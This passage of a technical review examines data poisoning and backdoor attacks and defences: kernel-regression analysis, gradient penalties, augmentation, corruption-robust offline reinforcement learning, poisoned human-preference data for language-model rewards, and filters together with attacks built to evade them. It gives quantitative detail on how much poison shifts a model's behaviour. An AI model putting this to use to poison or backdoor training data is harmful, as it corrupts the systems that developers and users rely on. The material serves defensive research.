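Granziol, in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which bases each prediction on how similar the new input is to every training record and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. If m poisoned records are nearly identical, they shift the output on a triggered input in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{n\lambda + k m}$$

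where n is the number of training records and k is the similarity of a poisoned record to itself. With k = 1, n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, 50 poisoned records produce half of the largest possible shift, and 450 produce 90% of it. Raising λ tenfold multiplies both numbers by ten.

By the same formula, a penalty also weakens the effect of rare good data. At this λ, a single clean record unlike any other (m = 1) has only 2% of its full effect, compared with 50% for a group of 50 matching poisoned records.

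A larger λ always reduces the shift in this formula, but it can still raise the attack success rate. The formula describes the average change in output, while the success rate is the chance that the output crosses a decision boundary, which also depends on the spread. In the ridge regression example, the average fell as λ rose, but the success rate increased because the spread fell faster.

A trained network can map different poisoned images to similar internal features, which makes the assumption that poisoned records are nearly identical more plausible. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poisoned data, Granziol measured how far the average features of the other nine classes lay from those of the adversary's target class. The distances were 5.1 to 6.2 for clean images and 1.1 to 1.8 for images with the trigger.

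The defence in the paper is a penalty on input gradients, which measure how quickly the loss L changes as the pixels x change:

$$\text{training objective} = L + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert^2$$

The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. A backdoored network changes its answer when a few pixels change, so its loss must rise steeply somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one. The penalty discourages steep changes but applies only at the training images, so the loss could still be flat around both images and steep between them.

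In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector. Granziol shows that penalising this gradient amounts to raising λ, so the gradient penalty could also make a trigger more effective there. In a deep network, the gradient penalty and weight decay differ. Small weights in many successive layers can still combine to make the output change sharply with the input, and many image networks rescale each layer's output, so shrinking the weights may not change the response at all. A gradient penalty can therefore help a network resist a backdoor even if weight decay does not.

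The paper also proves, for kernel regression, that a larger κ reduces the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit, and worsens the fit to the training data. Granziol calls this trade-off between safety and performance unavoidable. But a looser fit to the training data sometimes improves accuracy on new data, so the evidence for a loss of test accuracy comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

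### What the gradient penalty achieved

Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, with poisoning fractions from 0.1% to 3%. On both datasets, attack success rose with the poisoning fraction. Increasing κ lowered both attack success and test accuracy. The penalty also reduced the success of a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, by more than it reduced accuracy.

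The penalty was much more effective when combined with data augmentation, here random cropping and flipping of the training images. Augmentation alone did not stop the backdoor, but with both defences the adversary had to poison a much larger share of the data. The table shows results with augmentation and 2% poisoned data after 90 and 450 epochs, or passes through the training data. Granziol does not name the dataset, but the accuracy suggests CIFAR-10.

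| κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs (%) | Attack success, 90 epochs (%) | Accuracy, 450 epochs (%) | Attack success, 450 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

With 90 epochs of training, raising κ from 30,000 to 100,000 lowered accuracy by four points and nearly eliminated the backdoor. Longer training restored the lost accuracy, but attack success rose back to 71%. The paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning is therefore too strong.

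The paper also argues that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety, but the improvement in the table is small. The network trained for 450 epochs with the strongest penalty performed almost exactly like the one trained for 90 epochs with κ = 30,000. At an attack success rate of about 82%, longer training added 1.4 points of accuracy.

The 2% figure understates how many different images were poisoned over the whole run, because in this experiment the program chose a new random 2% of the images from other classes in every epoch. After 90 epochs, about 84% of those images had appeared with the trigger at least once, and after 450 nearly all had. Longer training therefore also exposed the network to more poisoned images. An adversary could change the selection every epoch only by controlling the training program. When the poisoned images stayed the same throughout,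 attack success was slightly lower but the pattern was similar.

### Augmentation without a gradient penalty

Other studies also found that simple augmentation alone gives little protection. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024), most image backdoors succeeded more than 95% of the time despite random cropping and flipping, and the weakest succeeded 65% of the time. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested classifiers of brain signals with 5% poison and found that adding noise, rescaling the signals and shifting their frequencies had no significant effect overall. In *GhostWord* (2026), augmentation only slightly reduced the success of a backdoor in Lithuanian speech recognition. This is probably because a cropped or noisier record still has the adversary's label and usually still contains the trigger.

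Mixup breaks that link more directly by blending pairs of training images and their labels. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), the attack succeeded only 47.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence. Mixup cut that to 24.4%. Adding calibrated noise to the gradients during training, which limits how much the model learns from any single record, cut it to 27.7%.

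An adversary who expects augmentation can design poison to survive it. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that most existing clean-label backdoors became less effective when the developer added images made by a generative model. The paper also presents an attack designed for this setting. In most cases, this attack succeeded more than 70% of the time even when the adversary guessed the wrong model.

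### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each training input in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to give the right answer on the altered input. For small alterations, this is nearly the same as penalising the length of the input gradient, so it should have similar benefits and drawbacks. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) found that adversarial training and data augmentation both made clean-label backdoors less successful but also reduced test accuracy. A strengthened version of the attack did better against both defences.

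More detailed figures exist for a related problem, "unlearnable" data, in which every training image contains a faint pattern specific to its class. A model that relies on these patterns fails on clean images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 altered in this way. With patterns of moderate strength, ordinary training gave 10% accuracy on clean images, no better than guessing, while adversarial training gave 87% but took 37 minutes instead of 15.

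Zhao and colleagues also tried a penalty on weights that lie far from their layer's average, which took no longer than ordinary training. Against faint patterns it worked almost as well as adversarial training, but with the strongest patterns accuracy reached only 47%. They had designed the penalty to prevent a different failure, in which a network trained against one quick attack suddenly loses its resistance to others. A plain L2 penalty did not prevent it. These experiments support the view that stronger signals are harder to suppress, but they used patterns that were in every image, while a backdoor's trigger is in only a few.

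### Shorter and slower training

Stopping training early also acts as regularisation, because the model has less time to fit unusual records. Cinà and colleagues compared 10 and 50 epochs of fine-tuning for two pretrained networks on ten classes of photographs.

| Network and poisoning fraction | Attack success, 10 epochs (%) | Attack success, 50 epochs (%) | Clean accuracy, 10 epochs (%) | Clean accuracy, 50 epochs (%) |
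|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% | 41.6 | 52.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| ResNet-50, 5% | 72.0 | 80.7 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| ResNet-18, 15% | 88.0 | 88.9 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-50, 15% | 94.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

Stopping early lowered attack success by about ten points when 5% of the data was poisoned, but by less than one point at 15%. The larger network was more vulnerable in every comparison. *Mithridates* (2023) likewise warns that networks memorise unusual records, including backdoors, more easily when they are larger or trained for longer.

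Early stopping cannot do much against a trigger that the network learns in the first few epochs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives some reason to expect that networks learn triggers this early. Its defence adds a second branch to absorb the trigger, and the term that keeps the main network from learning the trigger has to be strongest in the early epochs.

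The learning rate, the size of each training step, had a larger effect in Granziol and Flynn's experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning fraction | Accuracy, rate 0.01 (%) | Attack success, rate 0.01 (%) | Accuracy, rate 0.03 (%) | Attack success, rate 0.03 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84.9 | 2.4 | 88.9 | 77.2 |
| 0.3% | 84.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| 1% | 84.1 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| 3% | 84.3 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 97.7 |

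With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the lower learning rate almost eliminated the backdoor but reduced accuracy by four points. At 1%, it would reduce accuracy by five points and attack success by only five. The learning rate was also the only setting with a pronounced effect in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), which fine-tuned language models whose weights already contained a backdoor.

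### From classifiers to policies

None of these experiments trained a policy, so it remains unclear how well these defences would protect one. Some would need changes first. Flipping a road image, for example, turns a left bend into a right one, so the developer would also have to reverse the recorded steering. A penalty on input gradients strong enough to make a driving policy ignore a small trigger might also make it ignore small details it must react to, such as a distant brake light.

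## Does regularised policy learning withstand corrupted data?

Learning a policy from a fixed log already involves regularisation, though usually not a penalty on weights. Without it, the learner would favour actions that look good only because the log contains no evidence against them. Developers designed this regularisation to handle sparse data, not an adversary. It limits the effect of some false records but increases the effect of others.

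### Four devices called regularisation

| Device | What it discourages | What it should resist | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour constraint | Actions far from the recorded ones | False rewards | False actions, which the policy then copies |
| Pessimism | Actions with few records | A few records that make a rare action look good | Changes that hide some records of a good action |
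| KL penalty | Probabilities far from those of a reference policy | Moderately false rewards | A poisoned reference policy |
| Search for flat minima | Parameters that fit the data only if nothing shifts | Scattered errors | Little by itself, but consistent false records can have flat minima too |

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour constraint in the learner TD3+BC as a training penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, which pulls the policy towards the average recorded action. Suppose good drivers always steer at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If random values replace 40% of the recorded actions, the average falls to 0.48. If an adversary enters −1 in those records instead, it falls to 0.08. False rewards do not change this average.

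A simple form of pessimism subtracts 1/√n from the average reward of an action with n records. A familiar action that averages 0.7 over 100 records then scores 0.6. Suppose an adversary forges records in which a bad action, otherwise absent from the log, earns 1. One forged record would fool a learner that compares plain averages, but it takes at least seven to fool the pessimistic learner. If the familiar action had 10,000 records, the adversary would still need only 11. This form of pessimism therefore forces the adversary to forge more records, but the number needed hardly grows with the size of the log.

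The same rule can help an adversary who hides evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a better action than the familiar one earns 0.9 over 16 records. It scores 0.65, so the learner prefers it. If the adversary alters the states in six of those records so that they seem to belong to another situation, the score drops to 0.58 and the learner returns to the familiar action.

### A KL penalty limits false rewards but keeps false behaviour

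A KL penalty is a behaviour constraint on probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The learner maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence of its policy from a reference policy, which gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two actions, both with a true reward of 0, and poison raises the reward of the bad one to 1.

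| Reference probability of the bad action | Its reward | Final probability, β = 1 | Final probability, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 (false) | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 (poisoned) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (poisoned) | 1 (false) | 0.73 | 0.99 |

A strong penalty keeps a false reward from doing much harm, but it cannot correct a reference policy that already contains poisoned actions. Raising a bad action's probability under the reference policy from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies its odds by nine, which has the same effect as a false reward of about 2.2β, where β is the penalty weight.

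A developer who suspects false rewards should raise β, while one who trusts the rewards but suspects the recorded behaviour should lower it. For example, if the bad action had a correct reward of −1, a policy trained with the poisoned reference would choose it with probability 0.27 at β = 1 and less than 0.01 at β = 0.2.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the offline learners in the attacks described earlier, aims for a policy of the same form. According to *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, the logged behaviour is the reference and each action's estimated advantage replaces the reward. The reference and the advantage estimates come from the same log, so an adversary who can write whole records can corrupt both.

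### Poisoned human preferences

Developers of language models often learn rewards from people's comparisons of two answers. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. If a share p of the comparisons favour the bad answer, the fitted difference is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the KL formula gives

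$$\text{final odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose honest raters are evenly split and an adversary who controls 10% of the comparisons always chooses the bad answer, so the bad answer wins 55% of comparisons (p = 0.55). If the reference probability of the bad answer is 0.1, its final probability is 0.12 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.86 at β = 0.05, so when the penalty is weak, a slight bias in the comparisons can make the policy strongly favour the bad answer.

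Coverage also matters here, because an adversary with 1% of all comparisons may have supplied every comparison that involves some rare answer. If all of them favour that answer, its fitted reward has no finite limit unless the developer also regularises the reward model. Without that regularisation, no fixed β can offset the reward.

In the threat model of *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the adversary inspects the data and may change both the labels and the behaviour that raters compared, in up to a fraction ε of the comparisons.

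### A loss that no learner can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any learner could do if an adversary replaced a fraction ε of the transitions. They studied problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, and episodes last H steps. In the worst case, every learner's loss of return grows at least in proportion to dHε.

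The simplest case has a finite number of states and actions, with one feature for each state-action pair. With 50 pairs, at least one has no more than 2% of the records, so an adversary who controls 1% of the whole log can forge half of that pair's records. The learner can't tell whether the pair is good or the adversary made it look good, and choosing wrongly lowers its return. For 20 steps with average rewards between 0 and 1, the argument gives an unavoidable loss of 5 out of a possible 20 in one of the two cases.

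This is the same problem as for the car in fog, except that the learner faces it in every state and for every action, and the adversary can concentrate its corruption where the learner is most vulnerable. The result holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and the learner decides in advance how to distribute its data collection. Once the number of features d reaches 1/ε (100 features for 1% corruption), no learner can guarantee a useful policy.

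Zhang and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, estimating values with a form of regression that tolerates corrupted records. If the log covers every direction in the feature space, the loss that remains after unlimited data is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(\sigma + H)\,H^{2}\,\varepsilon}{\xi}$$

where σ is the noise in the rewards and ξ measures how well the log covers its least covered direction. The guarantee is empty when ε exceeds ξ, because the adversary could then corrupt everything the log contains about that direction.

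Ye, Yang and colleagues extended the theory beyond linear problems in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023). Their learner gives less weight to records where its estimates are uncertain. They measure corruption by its total size ζ rather than by the fraction of false records. In linear problems with d features and n episodes of data, the loss from corruption grows as ζd/n, which matches the known lower bound.

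A guarantee can have the right form and still be too loose to use. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* proves that corruption costs IQL at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

in addition to ordinary imitation errors. R_max is the largest reward, N is the number of records and M, which is at least 1, measures poor coverage. In this formula, ζ counts errors in rewards and next states twice and includes only the logarithm of changes to the recorded behaviour. If γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and 1% of them are wrong by 1, the formula allows a loss of about 2,800. The largest possible return is 100.

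### Why the learner needs to know ε

Datasets rarely have full coverage. When coverage is incomplete, Zhang and colleagues' method subtracts a pessimism bonus from the value of poorly covered actions. Setting that bonus requires knowing ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted, and they prove that no learner can avoid this requirement in general.

Suppose that in a log of 1,000 records, a rare action appears ten times and always earns 1, while a familiar action earns 0.6. If the log is clean, the learner should choose the rare action. But an adversary who controls 1% of the records may have forged all ten, and the rare action may actually earn nothing. The log is identical in both cases. A learner that assumes the corrupted fraction ε is zero will choose the rare action and risk losing 0.6, while one that assumes ε is 1% will choose the familiar action and lose 0.4 if the log is clean.

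Developers rarely know ε, so they have to guess an upper limit. A high guess makes the learner ignore rare good actions, as an overly strong weight penalty does in a classifier.

### Sparse, changing and shared environments

In many modern problems the number of features exceeds the number of records, which makes the earlier guarantees useless. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only some of the features matter, but the learner doesn't know which. They found that pessimism can then fail, because a separate bonus for each state and action has to allow for uncertainty about all the features, and it can become so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

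Their solution is to be pessimistic about the value of a whole policy instead. If the log covers one good policy, the loss from corrupted trajectories grows as √(sε) rather than √(dε), where s is the number of features that matter, d is the total number of features and ε is the corrupted fraction. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, this term is about 32 times smaller. The best version requires a search too slow for large problems, and a faster version has a larger error. In the regression step, the squared error due to corruption grows as √ε instead of ε. At 1% corruption, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, before other factors.

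*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies policies that change their own environment, such as a recommender that alters its users' tastes. The developer repeatedly retrains the policy on new data, of which a fraction ε is corrupt, aiming for a stable policy that further retraining would not change. The paper's method replaces the average of the gradients with a trimmed one. For each coordinate, it finds the median, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of values closest to it and averages those. The final policy's distance from the stable one then has an upper bound that grows with √ε.

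Their experiment separates the effects of trimming and the penalty. Policies moved around a grid of 64 cells, and both versions of the learner had the same quadratic penalty. With 1% corruption, the untrimmed version swung more widely as the false rewards grew, while the trimmed version hardly changed. The weak penalty alone did not stabilise training. Raising ε affected both versions. The experiment measured how much the policy changed between rounds, not how much return it lost.

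With several agents, the aim is usually an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Nika and colleagues derive a guaranteed limit on the distance from equilibrium. The limit grows almost in proportion to the corrupted fraction ε if the preference data cover everything, but with √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it. In the second case, cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the limit only tenfold. The limit also grows with the number of agents.

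### Learning from the wrong rewards

Some offline learners do well even when the rewards are badly wrong. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Li and others, which found that certain biases can unintentionally make offline learning more robust to false rewards. Researchers call this effect a survival instinct.

CQL, a pessimistic learner, kept most of its score on one log after Xu, Gumaste and Singh reversed every reward in it. Its pessimism may explain this. Suppose someone replaces every reward in a robot's log with 0, and a pessimistic learner assigns a value of −10 to any move outside the log. The recorded behaviour is worth 0, so the learner stays within it. If the log came from a robot that walked well, the new policy will probably walk too.

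How well regularisation protects the learner depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. An adversary who can add trajectories may exploit the regularisation, because it keeps the learner close to the recorded behaviour whether that behaviour is true or false.

At their usual settings, the standard tests replace each corrupted reward with a random number between −30 and 30 (*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, 2024). *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) explains that the range is so wide because smaller random changes to rewards had little effect.

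Even these large errors partly cancel. Replacing the rewards in 30% of the records with random values that average zero shrinks every action's average reward by about 30%, which tends to leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The noise remaining in an action's average is about 0.3 with 1,000 records of that action and about 3 with ten.

### Scores for each corrupted element

IQL limits the damage from false data in two ways. It estimates values only from actions in the log, so it doesn't need values for unseen actions. It then learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average. The 2023 study introduced Robust IQL (RIQL), a version designed for corrupted logs.

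He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, tested both learners with random corruption in 30% of the data. The logs contained behaviour of mixed quality from three simulated robots. As before, a random policy scores roughly 0 and an expert 100.

| Corrupted element | HalfCheetah, IQL | HalfCheetah, RIQL | Walker2d, IQL | Walker2d, RIQL | Hopper, IQL | Hopper, RIQL |
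|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 21.4 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 32.2 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Actions | 42.9 | 43.5 | 64.7 | 85.9 | 93.4 | 75.9 |
| Rewards | 41.9 | 43.6 | 77.2 | 81.8 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
| Next states | 37.1 | 42.0 | 14.9 | 80.0 | 0.8 | 44.6 |

Houssaini and colleagues list IQL scores of 45, 73 and 95 on clean versions of these logs, an average of 71. By comparison, false actions did IQL little harm, with an average of 67, but false next states cut the average to 18. RIQL averaged 56 with false next states, and this kind of corruption accounts for about two thirds of RIQL's overall advantage over IQL.

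Behaviour cloning barely changed under random corruption in the 2023 study, but it scores only 29 on average on these logs when they are clean. IQL did better than that even with corrupted states or rewards, so behaviour cloning can be a poor choice despite its robustness.

Random corruption of 30% also poorly predicts the damage from a deliberate attack. Random rewards did not visibly lower IQL's score on Walker2d, but the optimised reward attack by Xu, Gumaste and Singh cut its score on a similar dataset by 60%.

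### What makes RIQL more robust

In the 2023 study's ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time, weighted imitation contributed more to IQL's robustness than value estimation did. RIQL keeps weighted imitation and makes three changes to IQL.

Rescaling all states to a common range keeps features with large values from dominating. This improved IQL under all four kinds of corruption.

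The second change addresses false next states, which occasionally produce extreme value targets. RIQL replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This limits how much any single record can influence the estimate. Suppose a learner estimates a value from nine records at 0 and one false record at 100. Squared error gives an estimate of 10, while the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 0.11. In the experiments, this change made IQL much more robust to false next states.

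The Huber loss relies on most of the relevant records being correct. If the log has only three records for a situation and two of them are false, squared error gives an estimate of 67 and the Huber loss gives 99.5. A robust loss can therefore make a small attack more effective in situations with few records.

RIQL's third change is to train several value networks and use a low quantile of their estimates, which is less extreme than their minimum. IQL trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. This pessimism penalises corrupted data, but it made training unstable when next states were corrupted.

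Later studies did not consistently reproduce RIQL's advantage. The table shows average scores over the same three robots when 30% of the data had randomly corrupted states.

| Study | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 28.1 | 22.7 |

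RIQL's score on Hopper ranged from 34 to 78 across the three studies, so a ranking from any one of them is unreliable. Differences in set-up may have affected the scores. For example, Liu and colleagues store whole trajectories, so a corrupted state also appears as the next state in the preceding transition.

### Flat minima

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, from November 2025, changes the optimiser and keeps the learner's loss the same. At each step, the optimiser moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours parameters for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. The paper's hypothesis is that corrupted data create sharp minima, where a slight change in the parameters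 causes large errors.

| Corruption of 30% of the data | IQL | IQL, flat minima | RIQL | RIQL, flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

These are averages over three robots and two kinds of corruption, one affecting only states and the other several elements. IQL improved in all 12 combinations. RIQL got worse in four of them, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. Nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption came from one combination, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 over three training runs.

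In an ablation with RIQL, applying the method to the network that estimates the value of states raised the average score from 26 to 29, while applying it to the policy alone or to the action values alone lowered the score. The best ρ ranged from 0.1 to 1, depending on the robot, learner and type of corruption, so a developer who doesn't know how the log is corrupted would find it hard to choose one.

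The optimiser searches for a flat minimum of the loss on the corrupted data. False records that agree with one another can produce a minimum as flat as true records do, so there is no general reason to expect the optimiser to protect against a consistent attack.

### Repairing the log

ADG, the method of Liu and colleagues, is designed to repair the data before a policy is trained on them. It uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise. The first model trains on the corrupted log with so much added noise that clean and corrupted records look alike, which keeps it from memorising the corruption. ADG then flags suspicious records using this model's estimate of the noise in each one, given the records before and after it. A second model trains on the unflagged records and reconstructs the flagged ones.

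The table shows average scores on 12 tasks before and after repair, again with 30% corruption. "All elements" means states, actions and rewards together. Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions by predicting the next one from the preceding sequence. RDT is a version designed for corrupted data.

| Learner | Random, states | Random, all elements | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, all elements |
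|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the log raised every average score, and IQL trained on a repaired log did better than RIQL trained on an unrepaired one in all four settings. The two sequence models scored well above the other learners, which fits the evidence that supervised learning of actions withstands random errors.

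CQL's results show the limits of pessimism. On the three robots with full-size logs, CQL averaged 37 when only the states were corrupted, compared with 28 for IQL. When random errors affected states, actions and rewards, CQL fell to almost zero, while IQL scored 21. The survival instinct may protect a learner from false rewards, but only if the data reliably record which actions belong to which states.

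The adversarial corruption was often less harmful than random corruption. IQL, RIQL and Decision Transformer had higher average scores under it when the data was not repaired. The attack lowers the values that a previously trained network estimates. This is easier than solving the full bilevel problem, but it does not necessarily lower the return of the policy the victim eventually learns. A good score under this attack is therefore weak evidence of performance in the worst case.

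ADG is likely to work best against errors that look like noise. A diffusion model would be unlikely to flag a forged trajectory that follows the robot's normal physics but leads to the wrong place.

### Further practice on corrupted data

After a policy has learned from a log, a developer may let it continue to practise in the real environment. A study by He and colleagues tested whether this removes the damage from corrupted data. The robots acted normally during practice, but random corruption affected half of the trajectories as the system stored them for training.

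Ordinary further training raised IQL's average score from 44.5 to 50.3 but lowered RIQL's from 58.4 to 54.9. On Hopper with corrupted states, RIQL's score fell from 78.3 to 29.2. He et al. attribute part of the problem to corruption leaving small probabilities of bad actions in the policy. These do little harm when the agent always takes the most probable action, but during further training it tries other actions too. RIQL's policies had more of these small probabilities than IQL's, even though its value estimates were more robust.

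RPEX freezes the original policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step, both policies generate an action, and the system usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. An extra term strongly discourages actions that have both a low estimated value and a low probability. With RIQL as the starting point, RPEX raised the average from 58.4 to 75.2, compared with 66.6 without the extra term.

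RPEX did not help every policy. When the data contained false next states, IQL's score on Walker2d fell from 14.9 to 4.7 during practice. The extra term rates actions using the learned values, so it helps little when corruption has made those values unreliable.

### Drift Q-Learning and noisy demonstrators

Drift Q-Learning, published in June 2026, is a newer form of behaviour constraint. For each recorded state, the policy generates a set of candidate actions. Training pulls each candidate towards the recorded action, pushes the candidates apart so they don't all become identical, and moves them towards actions with higher estimated values. The parameter α sets the strength of the constraint.

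Houssaini and colleagues tested Drift Q-Learning on two tasks, in which a robot arm moves a cube and a four-legged robot finds its way through a large maze. They collected data with 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions chosen at random. Drift Q-Learning had the highest success rate on the cube task at all three levels. In the maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at 20% and 30%, and Drift Q-Learning was ahead only at 40%.

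The random actions seem to have been part of data collection. If so, the robot carried them out and the log contains their true consequences, from which a value-based learner can learn that the actions are bad. It would have more trouble with records in which a bad action appears to succeed, but the experiment did not test these because it left rewards and next states intact.

The best α also varied by task. In the maze, with clean data, performance collapsed late in training when α was too low, and on the cube task both very low and very high values hurt performance. In a separate toy problem, cutting the pull towards recorded actions to a hundredth of its normal strength made little difference, because the value estimates kept the policy from drifting. False rewards could corrupt those estimates, and the policy would then need that pull, which a low α weakens.

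## Filtering, reweighting and voting: what they add to a penalty

A penalty makes a model respond less to every record, including the good ones. A developer can instead remove suspicious records, give them less weight, or divide the log among many models that vote. These methods can undo damage that no penalty strength λ can, but they need conditions that a penalty doesn't, such as poison that looks unusual or a set of records known to be clean.

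### What a filter removes

TRIM, a filter for regression, trains a model on all the data, keeps the records that the model fits best, retrains on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. The developer has to decide beforehand how many records to remove.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a typical value from 100 records, 30 of which were written by an adversary. The other 70 are clean. Half of those are 0 and half are 2, so the right answer is 1. The table compares the plain average, the average after a penalty shrinks it by 10%, and the estimate from TRIM when it is set to remove 30 records.

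| Poison | Plain average | With the penalty | With TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 records at 20 | 6.7 | 6.03 | 1 |
| 30 records at 2 | 1.3 | 1.17 | 1.86 |

TRIM removes all the records at 20, because they lie furthest from the average. Poison at 2 is identical to half of the clean records, and it raises the average to 1.3. The zeros then fit worst, so TRIM removes 30 of them. This leaves the filtered estimate almost three times as far from the right answer as the plain average. The penalty makes little difference in either case.

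Another filter, SEVER, examines gradients, which measure how each record would change the parameters, and removes records with unusually large effects in a shared direction. Proda trains models on many small random groups of records, in the hope that at least one group is clean, and builds on the most successful model. At 30% poison, a random group of five records is entirely clean about 17% of the time, so with 63 groups the chance that none is clean is only 1 in 100,000. But five records are too few to determine the weights of a model with dozens of inputs.

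### Attacks designed to pass a filter

An adversary who knows about a filter can search only for poison records that the filter would accept. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added this restriction to the bilevel problem and approximated the solution in three ways. They tested five filters, including ones that remove records far from their neighbours and records that the model fits badly. Their attacks placed poison records close to one another so none looked isolated.

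Even with data filters in place, 3% poison raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed. The filters may still have prevented some damage, because Suya and colleagues later measured a rise of about 32 percentage points on Enron without any filter. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different attacks.

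A filter that looks for clusters can detect poison records that lie close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, designed four filters against an attack that places poison near the average of one class and labels it as the other. One filter flags records unusually close to their neighbours, and another uses distances from the class averages. Both found every poison record without a false alarm, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

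A third filter, which looks for tight clusters, was perfect on the digits and nearly perfect on the photographs. The fourth, which compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, wrongly flagged more clean records. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed all four after examining the poison that this attack produces, so the scores do not measure how the filters would perform against an unfamiliar attack.

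### When a filter does worse than nothing

In their 2026 regression study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured how often filtering backfires. Their adversary knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and its attacks ranged from ignoring the risk of detection to prioritising stealth. They used four datasets with 253 to 9,868 training records each and poisoned up to 45% of the data.

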